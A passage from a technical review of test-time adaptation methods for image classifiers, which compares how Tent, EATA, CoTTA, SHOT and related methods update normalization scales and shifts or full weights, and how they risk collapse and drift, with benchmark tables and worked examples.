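The proof replaces each target layer, with weights W\*, by two random layers with weights W₁ and W₂. Large shifts in the first layer make every value positive, so the ReLU leaves all of them unchanged. The second layer's shifts subtract the offset that this creates. The scales Γ₁ of the first layer then have to satisfy

W₂Γ₁W₁ = W\*.

This is a system of d² linear equations, one for each entry of W\*, with d² unknowns on the diagonal of Γ₁. Because the weights are random, the system has a unique solution with probability 1.

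In the stripes and spots example, two units needed different mixtures of two signals, so there were four weights to set but only two scales. The theorem would require four channels between the layers.

The required width grows quickly. To reproduce a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, which has 4,096 weights, the random network needs 4,096 channels, 524,288 frozen weights, and about as many trainable parameters as the target has. Giannou and colleagues show that a deeper network with skip connections can replace a wider one, but the total number of parameters grows at the same rate.

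*Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) extended the result to convolutional networks and many other activation functions, and slightly reduced the required width. Even so, this construction needs 36,864 channels to reproduce an arbitrary 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, or 36,801 if certain unusual targets are excluded. The widest layers of ResNet-50 have 2,048 channels. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that Tent can make an arbitrary correction to a network of ordinary size.

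The two proofs also show only that suitable scales and shifts exist. Giannou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to gradient-based training. In Burkholz's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scales and shifts computed to match a trained target gave better networks than those learned by gradient descent, so good values can evidently be hard to find even when they exist. Both proofs also hold the normalization statistics constant, whereas Tent recomputes them for every batch. Giannou and colleagues leave open how far one can adapt a trained network to a slightly different task through its normalization layers, which is much closer to what Tent does.

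### How Tent changes the features

Wang and colleagues studied how Tent changes a trained network by comparing the adapted network's features on CIFAR-100-C images with Gaussian noise to the original network's features on the same images without noise. They also trained an "oracle" on the noisy images' labels, which Tent doesn't have, to show what adaptation would do with them.

Noise moved the features away from the reference, and recomputing the normalization statistics moved them back toward it. Tent moved them further from the reference but closer to the oracle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient update differs from normalization in its effect, which is specific to the classification task.

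This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of plots of feature distributions for one type of corruption, with no numerical measure of the distance between them. Still, it is a reason not to judge an update by how well it restores clean features. Noise destroys some of the information in an image, and a classifier may do better to rely on what remains.

Another test shows that the learned scales and shifts are not tied to particular images. Wang and colleagues adapted the network on corrupted CIFAR-100 training images, then measured its error on the corrupted test images. The error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% after adapting on the test images. The improvement came from the training set's larger size, as the errors differed by less than 0.1 percentage points when the sets were equal in size.

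### Adding a way to mix channels

If the diagonal form holds Tent back, allowing channels to mix should improve it. Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *MixTTA*. They first measured how strongly noise changes the relationships between channels in a vision transformer, using the distance between the covariance matrices of clean and noisy features. The distance grew with the severity of the noise and was largest in the early layers. However, a covariance matrix also changes when the spread of a single channel changes, so the distance includes changes that per-channel scales can correct as well as those they cannot.

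Their method, MixTTA, adds a term to the usual scale and shift:

y = γx̂ + (AB)ᵀx̂ + β.

For a layer with C channels, A is a C × r matrix and B is an r × C matrix. With r = 4, the extra term mixes all the channels through only four combinations, which keeps the number of parameters small. B starts at zero, so adaptation begins from the same network as Tent. Jung and colleagues also force the diagonal of AB to zero so that it doesn't duplicate the scales. In addition, they weaken gradients along the direction that dominates the features. In a test on snow with an uneven order of classes, accuracy dropped sharply when gradients were not weakened this way.

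The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It includes Tent and four later methods that also update scales and shifts but add safeguards, such as ignoring or down-weighting unreliable images. The ResNet uses group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image over groups of channels.

| Base method | Vision transformer | With MixTTA | ResNet | With MixTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
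| No adaptation | 31.6% | – | 31.4% | – |
| Tent | 51.2% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| EATA | 61.7% | 63.5% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| SAR | 56.7% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 37.5% |
| DeYO | 63.8% | 65.6% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| ReCAP | 64.0% | 64.9% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Adding MixTTA to Tent raised the vision transformer's average accuracy by four percentage points, almost entirely because of gains on two of the 15 corruptions. On snow, Tent reached 18.1% without MixTTA and 57.2% with it. On frost, the figures were 21.2% and 41.6%. Tent alone had failed on both, barely improving on the unadapted network for snow and doing worse than it for frost. Across the other 13 corruptions, the average gain was only about 0.1 points, and accuracy fell on three of them. MixTTA seems to have helped Tent mainly by preventing such failures.

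ReCAP gives a better estimate of the effect of mixing itself, since it had no such failures on the vision transformer. It gained 0.9 points and improved on 14 of the 15 corruptions, a real but modest benefit for about 4% more running time. Jung and colleagues report no results for batch normalization, so it is unclear how much a network like the one in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments would gain.

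Accuracy peaked at r = 4 for all five methods on the vision transformer, and further mixing did not improve it. When Jung and colleagues replaced the diagonal matrix Γ with a full matrix, which can mix channels in any way, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the much larger number of parameters and the loss of the diagonal structure that had kept updates stable. The full matrix can represent everything that Tent can, but entropy minimization did not find a useful setting for it.

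Adding more scales and shifts did not help either. DeYO and ReCAP normally leave some of the transformer's blocks frozen. Updating the scales and shifts in all the blocks raised the number of updated parameters from 27,648 to 36,864 but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for DeYO and 1.6 points for ReCAP. MixTTA used 46,080 parameters and raised accuracy, so the kind of parameter mattered more than the number.

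### Adding new filters

Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, added small convolutions alongside the early layers of a trained network. The network multiplies their output by a learned coefficient and adds it to its own features. These buffer layers can combine channels and neighboring positions, so they can form new detectors. They need no training before deployment. In the basic version, the entropy loss updates only the buffer layers, and the original scales and shifts stay frozen.

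Buffer layers improved most on Tent when batches were very small. With a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C and batches of two images, Tent had an error of 82.6% and buffer layers had 37.1%. But recomputing the normalization statistics without any gradient updates gave 32.9%, so updating buffer layers was still worse than making no gradient update at all. With batches of 16, buffer layers had the lowest error of the three, at 20.3%, compared with 23.1% for Tent and 30.9% for recomputed statistics.

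Kim and colleagues also updated the buffer layers together with the scales and shifts. The table compares error rates under Tent's loss on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10-W, a long stream of test images whose characteristics change gradually.

| Test data | Batch size | Scales and shifts | Buffer layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2 | 96.3% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 4 | 78.9% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
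| ImageNet-C | 16 | 63.6% | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10-W | 2 | 89.3% | 64.1% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10-W | 16 | 59.7% | 30.3% | 57.6% |

On ImageNet-C with batches of 16, updating scales and shifts worked much better than updating buffer layers, even though buffer layers can make changes that scales and shifts cannot. Combining the two reduced the error by only 0.1 points. If missing detectors or fixed mixing were the main obstacle in this setting, the convolutions in the buffer layers should have helped more.

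On CIFAR-10-W, buffer layers halved Tent's error with batches of 16, but most of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues also updated the original scales and shifts. The network had the same added convolutions in both cases, so the benefit seems to come largely from leaving the original scales and shifts unchanged.

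## How far the restriction prevents drift

Wang and colleagues chose scales and shifts mainly for stability. The case for their choice has four parts:

1. Entropy has a worthless minimum in collapse, which *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes as an easy shortcut for the network.
2. Nothing in the loss refers to the original task, so an update can damage what the network learned at no cost, provided the predictions become more confident.
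3. Freezing the other weights preserves the learned detectors. Every filter still responds to the same patterns in its input, and the classifier head still links the same features to the same classes.
4. Updates can move the network in far fewer directions, so fewer of them lead away from the trained solution.

Entropy minimization has a useless minimum and makes no reference to the original task, whichever parameters it updates. The argument for Tent's choice therefore rests on keeping the learned feature detectors intact and giving the model fewer directions in which to change. Some of those directions still lead to collapse, so having fewer of them does not make the updates safe.

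### Reaching collapse with scales and shifts alone

If all the scales in the last normalization layer before the classifier head are zero, the layer outputs β for every image. The head then receives the same features and returns the same class scores each time, and the shifts β determine which class scores highest.

If h denotes the features of any image that the network assigns to class c, then setting β = th with a large t makes that class almost certain. If we ignore the head's biases, every input's class scores become t times the scores of that image. As t grows, the probability of c approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero for every input. The filters and the head keep their trained values.

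In ResNet-50, skip connections carry features around the last normalization layer, so the construction also has to set the scales and shifts to zero at the end of the other two blocks in stage 4 and in the normalization layer on that stage's first skip connection. In total, it sets 8,192 scales to zero in four layers.

A smaller example shows why the loss does not prevent drift. Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and two channels before the head. After a ReLU, the first channel's output is the score for A and the second channel's is the score for B. An image of A has normalized values of 1 and −1, and an image of B has −1 and 1.

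| Scales | Shifts | Probability of A, image of A | Probability of A, image of B | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0.924 | 0.731 | 0.425 |
| 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.040 |
| 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

With scales of 5 and no shifts, the network classifies both images correctly. Scales of 0 and a shift of 5 give the same entropy, but the network then assigns both images to A.

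Whether gradient descent moves toward collapse depends on the batch. Let s be the score for A minus the score for B. The gradient of the entropy with respect to s is −p_A p_B s. Shifts in the last layer can add the same amount to s for every image, and the gradient for that amount is the average of −p_A p_B s over the batch. If the predictions are balanced between the classes, the contributions cancel. If most of them favor A, the step raises s for every image, including images of B. Predictions on the next batch then favor A more, and later steps can continue the shift.

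Rusak and colleagues proved that, in a linear model with two data points, ordinary entropy minimization does not collapse to a state where all the outputs shrink to zero and the classes become equally likely. That state has the highest possible entropy, so the result does not rule out collapse to a network that confidently predicts one class.

### A single pass over shifted data

In short runs on corrupted images, Tent usually does little harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* compares Tent with recomputed statistics alone on a WideResNet-28 under all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The network was restarted from its original state for each condition. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for recomputed statistics.

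Tent did worse than the unadapted network in six of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes in appearance, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. At the lowest severity of the brightness corruption, Tent reduced accuracy by 1.14 points. Recomputing the statistics alone reduced it by 0.79 points, so the updates to the scales and shifts probably account for only about a third of a point.

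Tent helped most where the unadapted network was weakest. Under the most severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with recomputed statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

Wang and colleagues reported a much clearer failure when they adapted a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The unadapted network misclassified 71.3% of the photographs, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Random guessing would give 90%. The shift was difficult, but two domain-adaptation methods that trained on source and target data together reached error rates of 45.5% and 38.7%.

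One likely reason is that most of the initial predictions were wrong, so making them more confident mainly reinforced mistakes. But low initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-10 network started out just as inaccurate under impulse noise, but recomputing its statistics made most of its predictions correct before the gradient updates had much effect. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of recomputing the statistics alone on the MNIST-to-SVHN shift, so it is unclear how much of the extra error came from updating the scale and shift parameters.

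In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the data and to 6.5% after 100 passes. Making many updates therefore does not always cause drift, at least on an easy task where most predictions are right from the start.

### Repeated passes over the same data

On ImageNet, further passes were less safe. Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to four corruption types they had set aside for choosing settings. They updated only the scales and shifts, and measured mCE after each pass through the test images. Before any gradient updates, recomputing the normalization statistics gave an mCE of 60.2.

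| Passes | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 96.5 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 112.9 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 124.1 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 131.2 |

At the highest learning rate, the network was worse after one pass than before it and almost useless after five, so freezing the filters evidently did not prevent the decline. For comparison, a network that gave every image the same class would have an mCE of about 134 on these corruptions, based on the AlexNet errors that Rusak and colleagues list.

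The middle learning rate gave the best result of all after one pass, but the error then rose slowly. At the lowest rate, the error was still falling after five passes. With a small enough step, drift may take longer to appear than the experiment lasted. A user without labels has no direct way to find the best stopping point.

The effect of repeated passes also depends on the network. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, followed a similar pattern at a learning rate of 0.00025, reaching an mCE of 43.0 after one pass and 46.7 after four. A version trained on 3.5 billion additional images improved with every pass at the same learning rate, from 40.9 to 39.1.

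Drift can also show up as lower accuracy on the original kind of data. Rusak and colleagues adapted networks to corrupted images and then tested them on clean ImageNet images. Before testing, they recomputed the normalization statistics on the clean images so that any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the changed scales and shifts.

The original network had an accuracy of 74.2% in this test. Accuracy was 74.3% after adaptation to the mildest corruptions, 72.3% after medium ones and 68.0% after the most severe. Rusak and colleagues call the overall decrease slight. That is fair for mild corruptions, but a loss of six points would be serious for a system that returns to ordinary images after the corruption ends.

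Maharana and colleagues explain that this kind of forgetting matters in deployment because developers test a network's ability to generalize before they release it, and unlabeled updates can erode that ability afterward. Even with the weights frozen, the deployed network matches the tested one only if the program restores the original scales and shifts.

### Long streams

A deployed system may perform far more updates than these experiments did. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for testing adaptation over such long runs, called Continuously Changing Corruptions. Each run contains 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Every image has two corruptions, and across successive images one gradually fades as the other grows stronger. Press and colleagues adjusted the mixtures to keep the difficulty constant for an unadapted ResNet-50,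 so a fall in accuracy would reflect the adaptation and not harder images.

With its usual learning rate, Tent averaged 1.4% accuracy over the medium-difficulty stream, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network and 27.9% for recomputing the normalization statistics alone. The statistics were recomputed from the same noisy images, so the gradient updates must have caused the drop in accuracy. CoTTA, which updates every weight, also scored below the unadapted network.

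Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted network. This is looser than requiring the network to predict one class for every input, but at an accuracy of 1.4% the distinction makes little practical difference.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no such decline in a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six severe corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. The two results are compatible because the shorter stream had about 0.2% as many updates and its network had to distinguish 10 classes instead of 1,000. *RDumb++* (2026) describes Tent as highly effective under mild or short shifts but prone to collapse on long, changing streams.

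### A penalty on changing important scales and shifts

If freezing the other weights were enough to prevent forgetting, there would be no need to restrain the scales and shifts as well. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, concluded that there was. They observed that adapted networks were consistently less accurate than the original on ordinary images. Their method, EATA, updates the same parameters as Tent but adds a penalty to the loss:

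R = Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a scale or shift, θᵢ° is its original value, and ωᵢ measures its importance. To estimate ωᵢ, EATA runs a small set of ordinary, unlabeled images through the original network and treats the network's predictions as labels. It then uses the Fisher information, which is large for a parameter if small changes to it strongly affect the probabilities of those labels. As *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) explains, this calculation has to run only once, before adaptation begins.

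The penalty's gradient, 2ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°), pulls each parameter back toward its original value, more strongly the further it has moved and the more important it is. Shrinking the last layer's scales to zero would still lower the entropy, but it would also raise the penalty, because predictions on ordinary images depend on those scales. The set of ordinary images ties the loss to the original task, which Tent's loss does not do, but it also means EATA needs slightly more than a trained model and the target data.

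Niu and colleagues report that with this penalty a network can adapt continually without losing accuracy on ordinary images. EATA also skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, so the penalty may not be the only reason it outperforms Tent. Press and colleagues separate these effects by also testing ETA, which is EATA without the penalty. The table shows average accuracy on their long streams.

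| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

ETA and EATA update the same scales and shifts and select images by the same rules, but EATA adds a penalty for moving those parameters too far. At medium difficulty, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. This is probably the clearest evidence that restricting which parameters can change is not enough on a long stream, and that how far they can move also matters.

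The penalty has limits too. On a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), EATA averaged 38.5% on the medium streams, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found that its version of EATA differed from recomputed statistics by an average of only 0.09 points. It attributes this mainly to the selection of images, which left few to learn from, so a lack of drift can mean that a method is hardly adapting.

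Press and colleagues also tried restoring the original parameters after every 1,000 batches, using ETA's loss and no penalty. This gave 38.9% accuracy on the medium streams with ResNet-50, better than EATA. Updates to the scales and shifts evidently helped at first and became harmful as they accumulated.

### Which features the update strengthens

Short of collapse, an update can still make a network worse by giving more weight to the wrong features. *Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives which features gain weight in CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class.

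Their theorem considers two classes and a single normalization layer at the end of the image network. The layer multiplies each normalized feature v_h by a scale w_h, which starts at 1. Let a_h be the difference between the two text descriptions in feature h, and let p₀ and p₁ be the class probabilities. The difference between the two class scores is then s = Σ a_h w_h v_h, if the shifts are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the entropy for one image is

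∂H/∂w_h = −p₀p₁ s a_h v_h.

If the features are uncorrelated, averaging over the images removes the products of different features. One step with learning rate η then gives

w_h = 1 + η a_h² M_h,

where M_h is the average of p₀p₁v_h². Bao and colleagues measure the importance of a feature by its share of the total scale. With d features, that share is

r_h = (1 + η a_h² M_h) / (d + η Σ a_l² M_l).

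A feature therefore gains importance if a_h² M_h is above average. This favors features that differ between the class descriptions and vary strongly among the test images, particularly those the network is unsure about. (Strictly, M_h depends on the feature's average squared size, which matches its variance only if the feature is centered near zero.)

Suppose one feature reflects an object's shape and another reflects fog. The shape feature has a = 1 and an average square of 1. The descriptions differ less in the fog feature, so its a is 0.5. Let p₀p₁ be 0.2 for every image and η be 0.1. The scale for shape rises to 1.020. If the fog feature hardly varies and has an average square of 0.25, its scale rises only to 1.001, and shape gains importance relative to fog. But if foggy and clear images arrive together and the average square is 9, the scale for fog rises to 1.045. The network then relies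 more on fog, although fog carries little information about the class.

This explains how an update can do harm without changing any filter. But the theorem covers only one step in one layer and ignores changes to the shifts. It also fits layer normalization, which CLIP's vision transformers use, better than batch normalization. Batch normalization gives every channel the same variance across the batch, so M_h can differ between channels only through the weights p₀p₁.

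Bao and colleagues used the result in Ramen, a method that chooses better images for the update. For each test image, Ramen looks up earlier images with similar features, taking the same number from each predicted class. It updates the normalization layers on those images, makes a prediction and resets the parameters. On CIFAR-100-C with all 15 corruptions mixed, accuracy was 37.1% without adaptation, 41.2% with Tent and 46.1% with Ramen. Both methods update normalization layers by minimizing entropy, so Ramen's improvement over Tent came from the choice of images, the way it weights them and the resets.

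### Leaving every parameter alone

In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) go further and leave all the parameters unchanged. They argue that repeated updates on a narrow part of the target data make a network overspecialize. A camera on a vehicle, for example, may record the same few objects for many frames. If several batches contain only one class, minimizing entropy pushes the decision boundary away from that class and eventually past the examples of another.

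The failure is also hard to detect. In one experiment, Boudiaf and colleagues sorted the images by class and ran Tent with three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed at two of them, but the entropy curves did not clearly show it. Choosing the right settings would require labels and advance knowledge of the test conditions. When they tuned Tent for one set of conditions and used it in another, its accuracy was as much as 66 points lower than the unadapted network's.

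Their alternative, LAME, corrects the predictions instead of the network. It processes one batch at a time and looks for probabilities that stay close to the network's original ones but agree among images with similar features. If q_ik is the original probability of class k for image i, LAME repeatedly calculates

z_ik ∝ q_ik exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk),

where w_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbors of image i and 0 otherwise. An uncertain image thus moves toward the class that its neighbors favor. Nothing carries over to the next batch, so errors have no way to accumulate.

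For each method, Boudiaf and colleagues chose the group of settings with the highest average accuracy over 12 validation scenarios and kept it for seven test scenarios, which included corrupted images, unequal class frequencies and video. The table shows average accuracy for three ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. The settings were chosen using the first network.

| Network | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent | LAME |
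|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 52.1% | 49.3% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| Torchvision release | 53.4% | 50.4% | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 47.7% | 41.1% | 37.0% | 51.5% |

On the original release, Tent did about as well as recomputed statistics, so the gradient updates may have done no harm. The problem there could be misleading statistics from batches with few classes. On the Torchvision release, which has exactly the same layers, Tent was 22 points worse than recomputed statistics, which suggests that updating the scales and shifts caused the harm. Whether it is safe to update only these parameters therefore depends on more than which layers the network has.

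The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Tent, because the lowest learning rate Boudiaf and colleagues tried was 0.001, with Adam, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.00025 and a different optimizer on ImageNet. Lower rates might have reduced the damage. Still, a method that needs the right learning rate to avoid collapse is difficult to use without labels.

Leaving the parameters fixed also means giving up any improvement from updating them. Boudiaf and colleagues found that LAME gave no noticeable improvement on shuffled images with balanced classes, and in the worst cases it lost about half a point. Under the same conditions, Wang and colleagues reduced error on ImageNet-C by about six points by updating the scales and shifts.

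## Updating all weights or the whole feature extractor

Updating all of a network's weights changes its filters as well as the scales and shifts that Tent updates, so a full update can produce every network that Tent can, and many more. If it performs worse, the cause must therefore be the steps the optimizer takes. Published comparisons disagree on whether it does perform worse.

### Two results from the Tent paper

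In the first version of the Tent paper, *Fully Test-time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization* (2020), Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues report that minimizing entropy over all the weights gave error rates "worse than the baseline or no better" in every case. In the final version, they write that updating the full model "never improves over the unadapted source model". Neither version gives the error rates or the learning rate for this test, even in the appendices.

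Recomputing the normalization statistics had already lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C by nearly 25 percentage points. If the full update also recomputed the statistics, as Tent does, its gradient steps must have undone that whole improvement, because it ended up no better than the unadapted network. A loss that large looks more like collapse than a slightly worse choice of parameters, and a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

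In the final version, however, Wang and colleagues got a lower error on VisDA-C by updating every layer except the classifier head. In this benchmark, a network learns 12 object classes from computer-generated images and must then recognize them in photographs. The error was 39.6%, compared with 45.6% for Tent's usual update. This six-point difference is about as large as Tent's entire advantage over recomputed statistics on ImageNet-C.

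This choice of parameters comes from SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng proposed in 2020 for adapting a network without its source data. At least on this benchmark, the entropy loss can work when nearly all the weights are updated. The two results differ in the data and in whether the head stayed frozen, and the paper does not separate their effects. The earlier construction with scales of zero showed that freezing the head can't prevent collapse by itself.

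### A comparison on ResNet-50

Rusak and colleagues tested the choice with ResNet-50 on their four held-out ImageNet-C corruption types. They used a loss called robust pseudo-labeling, which takes the network's top class as the label. If p is the probability of that class, the loss is

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q,

with q = 0.8. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. The gradient with respect to the top class's logit is −p^q(1 − p), compared with −(1 − p) for cross-entropy. For an uncertain prediction with p = 0.2, the size of the gradient drops from 0.80 to 0.22. For a confident one with p = 0.9, it hardly changes, from 0.100 to 0.092. Uncertain labels, which are more often wrong, therefore have less influence on the update.

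| Parameters updated | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5 |
| Last layer | 60.2 |
| All weights | 51.5 |
| Scales and shifts | 48.9 |

Recomputed statistics alone also gave an mCE of 60.2 on these images, so training the last layer appears to have added nothing. From that starting point, the full update gained 8.7 points and the scales and shifts gained 11.3. Rusak and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier finding: updating all the weights did help, but about a quarter less than updating the scales and shifts. (Their table lists 5,300 scales and shifts, where a count gives 53,120. A decimal point has probably slipped.)

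This comparison is fairer than one at a single learning rate because Rusak and colleagues searched over four rates, from 0.0001 to 0.05, and over the number of passes through the data. However, they do not list the best rate for each set of parameters, and even 0.0001 may be too high for updating 25 million weights.

A second experiment shows more clearly where full updates go wrong. Rusak and colleagues minimized the prediction entropy of a small network on CIFAR-10-C. The network, WideResNet-26-1, has 1.5 million parameters and uses group normalization. The error rates below are averages of their results, calculated separately for the three noise corruptions and the other 12.

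| Corruptions | No adaptation | Scales and shifts | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 33.8% | 35.0% | 48.3% |
| The other 12 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| All 15 | 18.6% | 18.0% | 20.3% |

On each of the other 12 corruptions, the full update was at least as good as updating only the scales and shifts. It was far worse on the noise corruptions, and under Gaussian noise it raised the error from 39.1% before adaptation to 61.2%. The network was already making many more mistakes on noisy images, and changing all the weights probably reinforced those mistakes more strongly, just as it reinforced correct predictions on the other corruptions. The overall average doesn't show this difference. Someone who knew that the images would have only blur and weather corruptions might reasonably choose the full update.

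### Why the same learning rate has a stronger effect

For a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i and the sum covers every parameter that the optimizer updates. Every extra parameter adds a term that is positive or zero. The same learning rate therefore has a stronger effect on the predictions when more parameters can move.

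In the earlier example of a single image and a single channel, updating the scale and shift lowered the entropy from 0.832 to 0.818. The squares of the two gradients add up to 0.146. Suppose the optimizer also updates the three weights that connect the channel to the class scores. Each weight's gradient is the gradient for its class score multiplied by the channel's output of 1.5, which gives −0.425, 0.212 and 0.213. The sum of the squared gradients rises to 0.416, and the entropy falls to 0.788, about three times the earlier drop.

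The Adam optimizer has a similar problem. It moves each parameter by very roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. ResNet-50 has 481 times as many parameters as scales and shifts. If every parameter moves by the same amount, updating all of them moves the network about 22 times as far as updating only the scales and shifts, because distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters updated.

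Filter weights also tend to be small. If a typical weight is 0.03 and a typical scale is 0.3, a step of 0.001 changes the weight by about 3% but the scale by only about 0.3%. A learning rate that works for Tent will often be too high for a full update. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found no benefit, but that is a guess unless we know their learning rate.

### SHOT: a loss that discourages collapse

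Methods that successfully update most of a network usually do more than lower the learning rate. SHOT freezes the classifier head and trains everything before it with a loss that has three parts. The first two are

L = (average of H(p) over the images) − H(p̄),

where p̄ is the average of the predictions. Minimizing the first term makes individual predictions confident, as in Tent. Subtracting the second rewards the network for using many classes overall.

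In the two-class example from the discussion of drift, a correct network and a collapsed one had the same average entropy of 0.040, so Tent's loss was the same for both. SHOT's second term separates them by subtracting the entropy of the average prediction. The correct network's average prediction is an even split, which has an entropy of 0.693, so its loss under SHOT is 0.040 − 0.693 = −0.653. The collapsed network's average prediction has the same entropy as its individual predictions, so its loss is higher, at 0.040 − 0.040 = 0.

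This works when each batch contains a reasonable mixture of classes. If a camera records the same kind of vehicle for several minutes, the second term pushes the network to spread its predictions over classes that aren't there. Rusak and colleagues also caution that such terms add settings to tune, although they can improve on plain entropy minimization.

The third part of the loss uses pseudo-labels that depend on the whole target dataset. SHOT calculates an average feature vector for each class, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then gives each image the label of the nearest average, recalculates the averages from these labels and assigns the labels again. An image that the classifier head misclassifies can therefore get the right label if its features are close to those of other images in its class.

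SHOT repeats this over several passes through the target data, refreshing the labels as the features change. Errors in an early batch matter less than they would in a stream because SHOT can revise its labels before making final predictions. But it needs the whole dataset in advance and much more computation than Tent. Wang and colleagues reduced Tent's error on VisDA-C to 39.6% by updating the same parameters as SHOT while keeping Tent's loss, so their result shows the effect of the choice of parameters without SHOT's safeguards.

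### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and restored weights

CoTTA updates all the weights online, without returning to earlier images. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns from each batch and a teacher that supplies the labels. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly toward the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.

With the usual α of 0.999, each new version of the student contributes 0.1% to the teacher, so one bad batch has little immediate effect on the labels. That contribution takes about 690 updates to fade by half.

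In CoTTA, the student learns by cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, so the gradient for each class score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If both networks were identical and saw the same image, every gradient would be zero. The student learns from their disagreements, which arise because the teacher changes more slowly and, when its confidence in an image's label is low, averages its predictions over altered versions of the image. Entropy minimization, by contrast, keeps pushing an uncertain prediction toward greater confidence even without any other training signal.

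CoTTA also restores a random selection of weights to their original values after each update. *AR-TTA* (Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) tested CoTTA with a restoration probability of 0.01, so a weight goes 100 updates on average before CoTTA restores it. A weight that drifts steadily in one direction will therefore be, on average, about 100 updates' worth of movement from its original value, however long the stream runs. This limits drift, but a high learning rate can still do a lot of damage in 100 updates.

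### Tent and CoTTA at different learning rates

Sójka and colleagues tried three learning rates for Tent and for CoTTA, using the Adam optimizer and batches of only 10 images. Neither method reset the network to its original weights when conditions changed. One test set, SHIFT-C, has about 380,000 images of objects from a driving simulator. The network was trained on clear daytime scenes and then tested on 14 other combinations of weather and time of day. The table shows accuracy.

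| Test data | Method | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.00025 | Rate 0.00003125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 24.3% | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 49.3% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet-C | Tent | 0.6% | 3.1% | 29.3% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 3.8% | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| SHIFT-C | Tent | 63.4% | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| SHIFT-C | CoTTA | 74.3% | 78.6% | 76.2% |

On all three datasets, CoTTA was more accurate at the two higher rates and Tent was more accurate at the lowest. A comparison at a single rate could therefore have favored either method, depending on the rate chosen.

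With each method at its own best learning rate, Tent beats CoTTA on all three datasets, by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C, 4.1 on SHIFT-C and 14.0 on ImageNet-C. Lower rates might have improved both methods and changed this ranking, since Tent did best at the lowest rate tested on every dataset and CoTTA did so on ImageNet-C. CoTTA also differs from Tent in its loss and safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which parameters are updated.

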